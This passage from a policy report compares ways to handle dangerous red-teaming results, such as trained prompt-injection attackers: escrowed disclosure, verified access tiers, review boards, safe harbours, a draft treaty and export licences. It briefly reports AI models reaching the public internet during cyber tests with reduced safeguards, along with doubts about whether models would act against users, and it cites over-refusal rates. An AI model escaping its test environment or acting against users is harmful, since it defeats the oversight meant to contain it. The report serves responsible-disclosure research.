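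Partial release does little to stop skilled readers, who can often rebuild the attacker from the paper, especially when the team started from a small public model. It also makes the results harder to check, and the authors lose some of the credit they would get for releasing a popular tool.

Wasil and colleagues propose a partial answer to the problem of credit. A team would write up its finding, briefly explain why it is holding the work back, and store both documents in an encrypted repository that records the date. The paper would come out once another team published something similar, or after a set time if nobody did. Scientists have used cruder versions of this for centuries. Robert Hooke, for example, first announced his law of springs as an anagram so he could later prove that he had found it.

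Wasil and colleagues designed the repository mainly for discoveries that could speed up AI development, but it could also hold an attack method. The method would then stay secret for about as long as secrecy was useful. If AI agents can rediscover an attack within days, the paper might be released almost immediately. Someone would still have to judge whether two attacks were similar enough, and the second team would probably get some of the citations and press coverage. The repository would also need good security, since it would hold the papers that researchers considered too dangerous to publish.

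### Checking who gets access

An attacker's owner can share it with people whose identity has been verified, rather than withhold it from everyone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a similar rule for AI models' answers. A question about which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to make a virus that escapes the immune system. The wording is the same in both cases, and users can lie about their reasons or split a dangerous request into several questions that each look harmless.

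Under the proposal, a company and outside experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof a user needs to access each one. An identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, might be enough for moderate risks, while a higher-risk category might require a biosafety certificate. A classifier would check each answer as the model wrote it. If the answer fell into a restricted category and the user hadn't supplied the right proof, the system would refuse, though it could log doubtful cases for review instead.

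Wybitul estimates that even a crude version, which demanded proof for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, one existing safety filter wrongly refuses about 0.5%. If a company asked for proof only where its model now refuses everyone, legitimate users would lose nothing. But nobody has tested the scheme. It would link people's names to their questions, and it could shut out researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates. Red-teaming has no well-known equivalent of a biosafety certificate, so a company would probably have to rely on an applicant's employer or publications.

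Companies already use access control in some form. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists it as one of five current safeguards, along with filtering training data, further training, pre-release testing and monitoring.

OpenAI runs a programme close to Wybitul's idea for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access:

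| Version | Who can use it | Response in OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Refuses to write a working exploit for a publicly known flaw |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted defenders | Writes the exploit for a test environment, but won't run it against a live system |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group with stronger checks | Helps with live systems too, for authorised tests |

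OpenAI says it still blocks vetted defenders from activities such as stealing passwords and deploying malware. Since June 2026, individuals using the most permissive models have needed stronger account security, because anyone who took over an approved account would gain its permissions. GPT-5.5-Cyber differs from GPT-5.5 mainly in that it refuses fewer requests, not in its capabilities. The permissions still matter because GPT-5.5-Cyber's abilities were roughly on par with those of Anthropic's Mythos, according to a source cited in Axios's *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

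Alignment researchers have fewer options. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes a six-month programme that runs until February 2027 and gives selected outside researchers a stipend, technical support and access to OpenAI's models. They can work on subjects such as robustness and preventing misuse.

Deeper access has been harder to arrange. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that independent assessments help to "protect against blind spots". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, as Huo reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

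Apollo Research, a participant that tests models for dangerous behaviour, has complained that OpenAI narrowed its four-month pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). As a result, Apollo may not be able to determine whether the models would act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them. A model's owner sets the terms of access and can tighten them at any time, including when a tester is close to an awkward result.

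Generous access also carries risks. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during cyber-security tests by two approved outside partners, who were working with reduced safeguards. Checking who the partners were didn't prevent this, because they also needed a secure place to run the tests.

A research team could avoid some of these problems by keeping a trained attacker on its own server and letting approved people send it tasks. The team could then log what users did and close an account after misuse, whereas it can't take back weights it has already sent to someone.

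### Review before publication

The methods above leave publication decisions mostly to the researchers or the model's owner. Wasil and colleagues want AI companies to get a second opinion from a "catastrophic risk review board", which would include at least one member from each of the technical safety, governance and security teams.

Board members would first read the abstract and skim the paper, and could often clear it at that point. Otherwise they would read it in full, consider the possible effects of publication and write to the company's leaders, recommending that they publish the paper, withhold it or remove certain details. Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of about two weeks and expect only three to ten full reviews at the rate companies were then publishing. Each company would choose whether to make the recommendations binding.

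The obvious weakness is that the board works for the company. Wasil and colleagues worry that members might approve a paper their bosses want to publish because they fear being punished for blocking it. With red-teaming, the pressure could easily go the other way, since a company may welcome a decision that a paper exposing flaws in its product is too dangerous to release. An outside board would help with both problems, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that a third party could eventually run one. A three-person university team would need an outside board anyway, because it has no safety department.

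They also propose a questionnaire about possible misuse and alternatives to full publication. Checklists have reduced deaths in surgery, so a questionnaire could help. But unlike surgeons, who use a checklist before they operate, researchers might fill in the questionnaire after deciding to publish, and then write whatever justified the decision.

Some organisations restrict information long before anyone writes a paper. In 2022 the AI company Conjecture published its internal secrecy policy, which Wasil and colleagues cite as one of the field's first attempts at one. They suggest that other companies study the military practice of telling people only what they need to know. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published its work on capabilities because it didn't want to speed up AI development.

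Secrecy policies that limit how many employees know about a result can reduce leaks considerably. If each employee has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret, the secret has a 92% chance of leaking when 500 people know it but only a 5% chance when ten do. However, colleagues can't correct mistakes in work they don't know about. These policies also depend on managers knowing which results are dangerous, and a red-teamer may not know that until the attack works.

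Conferences have less control. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a checklist in 2021 that covers effects on society. Papers at ICML, another such conference, can include an "impact statement". The *FLARE-AI* paper, which appeared there in 2026, uses one to warn that attackers might target a central system for flaw reports. Such statements describe a risk but don't keep any information from readers. No major machine-learning conference is known to require authors to hold back working attacks. Rejecting a paper would also achieve little if its authors had already put it and the code online, as many do before they submit.

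### Protecting testers who act in good faith

A safe harbour limits misuse indirectly, by making it safer to look for flaws and report them. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting testers from lawsuits and account bans, but only if they follow published rules, disclose flaws responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information and obey other applicable laws. In a dispute, the tester would have to show that they had met these conditions.

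These conditions make coordinated disclosure partly enforceable, because a tester who posts a working attack without telling the developer could lose the protection. That threat might influence a researcher who depends on an account with the company, but it would not deter a criminal using a false name.

A safe harbour could also improve the testing. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) warns that red-teaming can turn into "security theater", because the results depend heavily on who tests and which threats they choose. It suggests that safe harbours could bring in a wider range of testers. A company's own team may test carefully for help with weapons but overlook prompt injection through a calendar invitation.

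Developers can offer most of this by contract without a new law, and some already do. But a contract binds only the company that signs it, so a tester who attacks an office assistant through another company's e-mail service may need permission from both. A company also can't exempt testers from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues give the example of image generators that produce sexual images of children, where possessing the evidence may itself be illegal. Few of the reporting systems they surveyed include guidance on this, and only legislation could protect a tester who saved such an image to report it.

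### A treaty that restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants much stricter limits. Its researchers think that artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) could well cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone building superintelligence. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

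The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty would also restrict research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, since better methods would otherwise undermine the limits on computing. It would restrict research on hardware and on training outside monitored sites as well.

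A central technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they would have to stop. Governments would also have to ban funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors inside organisations.

The article on restricted research exempts applications such as medical diagnosis, but not alignment research. The technical body could authorise larger training runs for "safety evaluations" if neither the United States nor China vetoed them. Scher and colleagues plainly want alignment research to continue, since one of their suggested conditions for lifting the limits is a strong alignment field with years of success.

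Most adversarial training would probably remain legal, since it has little effect on what models can do. Training from human feedback would be a harder case, because it made models much more useful. A new alignment method might also need to be on the approved list before anyone could try it on a large model. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could redraw these boundaries for 30 days without first asking the member states.

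The computing limits would hardly affect the university project described earlier, in which three researchers turn an open model with 8 billion parameters into a prompt-injection attacker. At six operations per parameter for each token, they could train on about 208 billion tokens (10²² ÷ (6 × 8 × 10⁹)) before reaching the lower threshold, far more than a small red-teaming project is likely to need. Training such a model from scratch would trigger an inspection, since it would take the 7.2 × 10²³ operations estimated earlier.

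The treaty would do little about present-day attacks, because people could keep using existing models and presumably keep jailbreaking them. Its ban on publishing prohibited research might also conflict with the First Amendment. The closest American precedent that Scher and colleagues cite is the rule that some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, and they acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether it is constitutional.

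### One project under each rule

Suppose the university team has persuaded its sponsor to give up the right to block publication. The team has a paper, its code, a set of attack examples and the trained attacker. The table shows who would probably receive each item if the team followed only one rule. The last row assumes that the US government has put trained attackers on its control list.

| Rule | Developers of the affected assistants | Checked researchers | Everyone else |
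|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Draft paper and attack examples at once | Nothing until the agreed date | Paper, code and examples after that date, and the attacker if the team wishes |
| Partial release | The same as everyone else | The same as everyone else | Paper and the code that measures success, but no examples or attacker |
| Verified access | All four, with the attacker on the team's server | The same as developers, after checks | Paper |
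| Review board | Probably a private report | Possibly the code and examples | Paper after about two weeks, perhaps without some details |
| Safe harbour | A private report, in return for protection | Whatever the team decides | Whatever the team decides, once it has reported the flaw |
| Draft treaty | All four, unless officials class the work as prohibited | The same | The same |
| Export licence | All four in the United States, except for foreign staff who need a licence to use the attacker | The attacker only with a licence, if they are foreign nationals | Anything the team chooses to publish |

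The practical differences are just as large:

| Rule | Main cost | Likely delay | Who can enforce it | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | A report to each developer | Commonly up to 90 days | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Anyone can take part, if they can find the right form |
| Partial release | Little | None for the paper | Nobody, beyond the team's employer or funder | They can read the work but can't fully check it |
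| Verified access | Vetting, hosting and logs | Depends on the checks | The host, by closing accounts | Favours people at recognised institutions |
| Review board | Several experts' time | About two weeks | The employer | Little, unless funders or publishers require it |
| Safe harbour | Little for the company | None | Courts, if the promise is binding | Helps them, if the company accepts their good faith |
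| Draft treaty | Inspections and lost research | Until the coalition lifts the limits, possibly decades, for prohibited work | Governments, with penalties | Binds everyone in member countries |
| Export licence | Lawyers, forms and secure storage | A month or more for a first licence | The government, with fines and prison | Falls hardest on foreign researchers and small groups |

The team can combine these options. It could report the attacks to the developers, publish the paper and the measuring code after a short outside review, and release the examples once the developers had fixed the flaws. It could also keep the attacker on its own server and give approved researchers access. If a suitable computer cost $2 an hour to rent, running it all year would cost about $17,500. That is much less than the $200,000 a year in the earlier example of a five-person group under heavy controls, although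 somebody would also have to vet the applicants.

However, if the US government ever put trained attackers on its control list, a vetted researcher in London would need a licence as well as the team's approval. If the government wanted teams to share attackers carefully, it would have to exempt this kind of access. Otherwise, teams would have a reason to post the weights online instead.

The main advantage of a licensing rule is that the government can punish people who break it. That matters for a company selling an unpublished attacker to a foreign intelligence service, which none of the voluntary rules would stop. It matters much less for a careless researcher who wants to put an attacker online, since published material is generally exempt. Employers and funders have more influence over that researcher, because a university can discipline its staff and a funder can make private reporting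 or limited release a condition of the grant.
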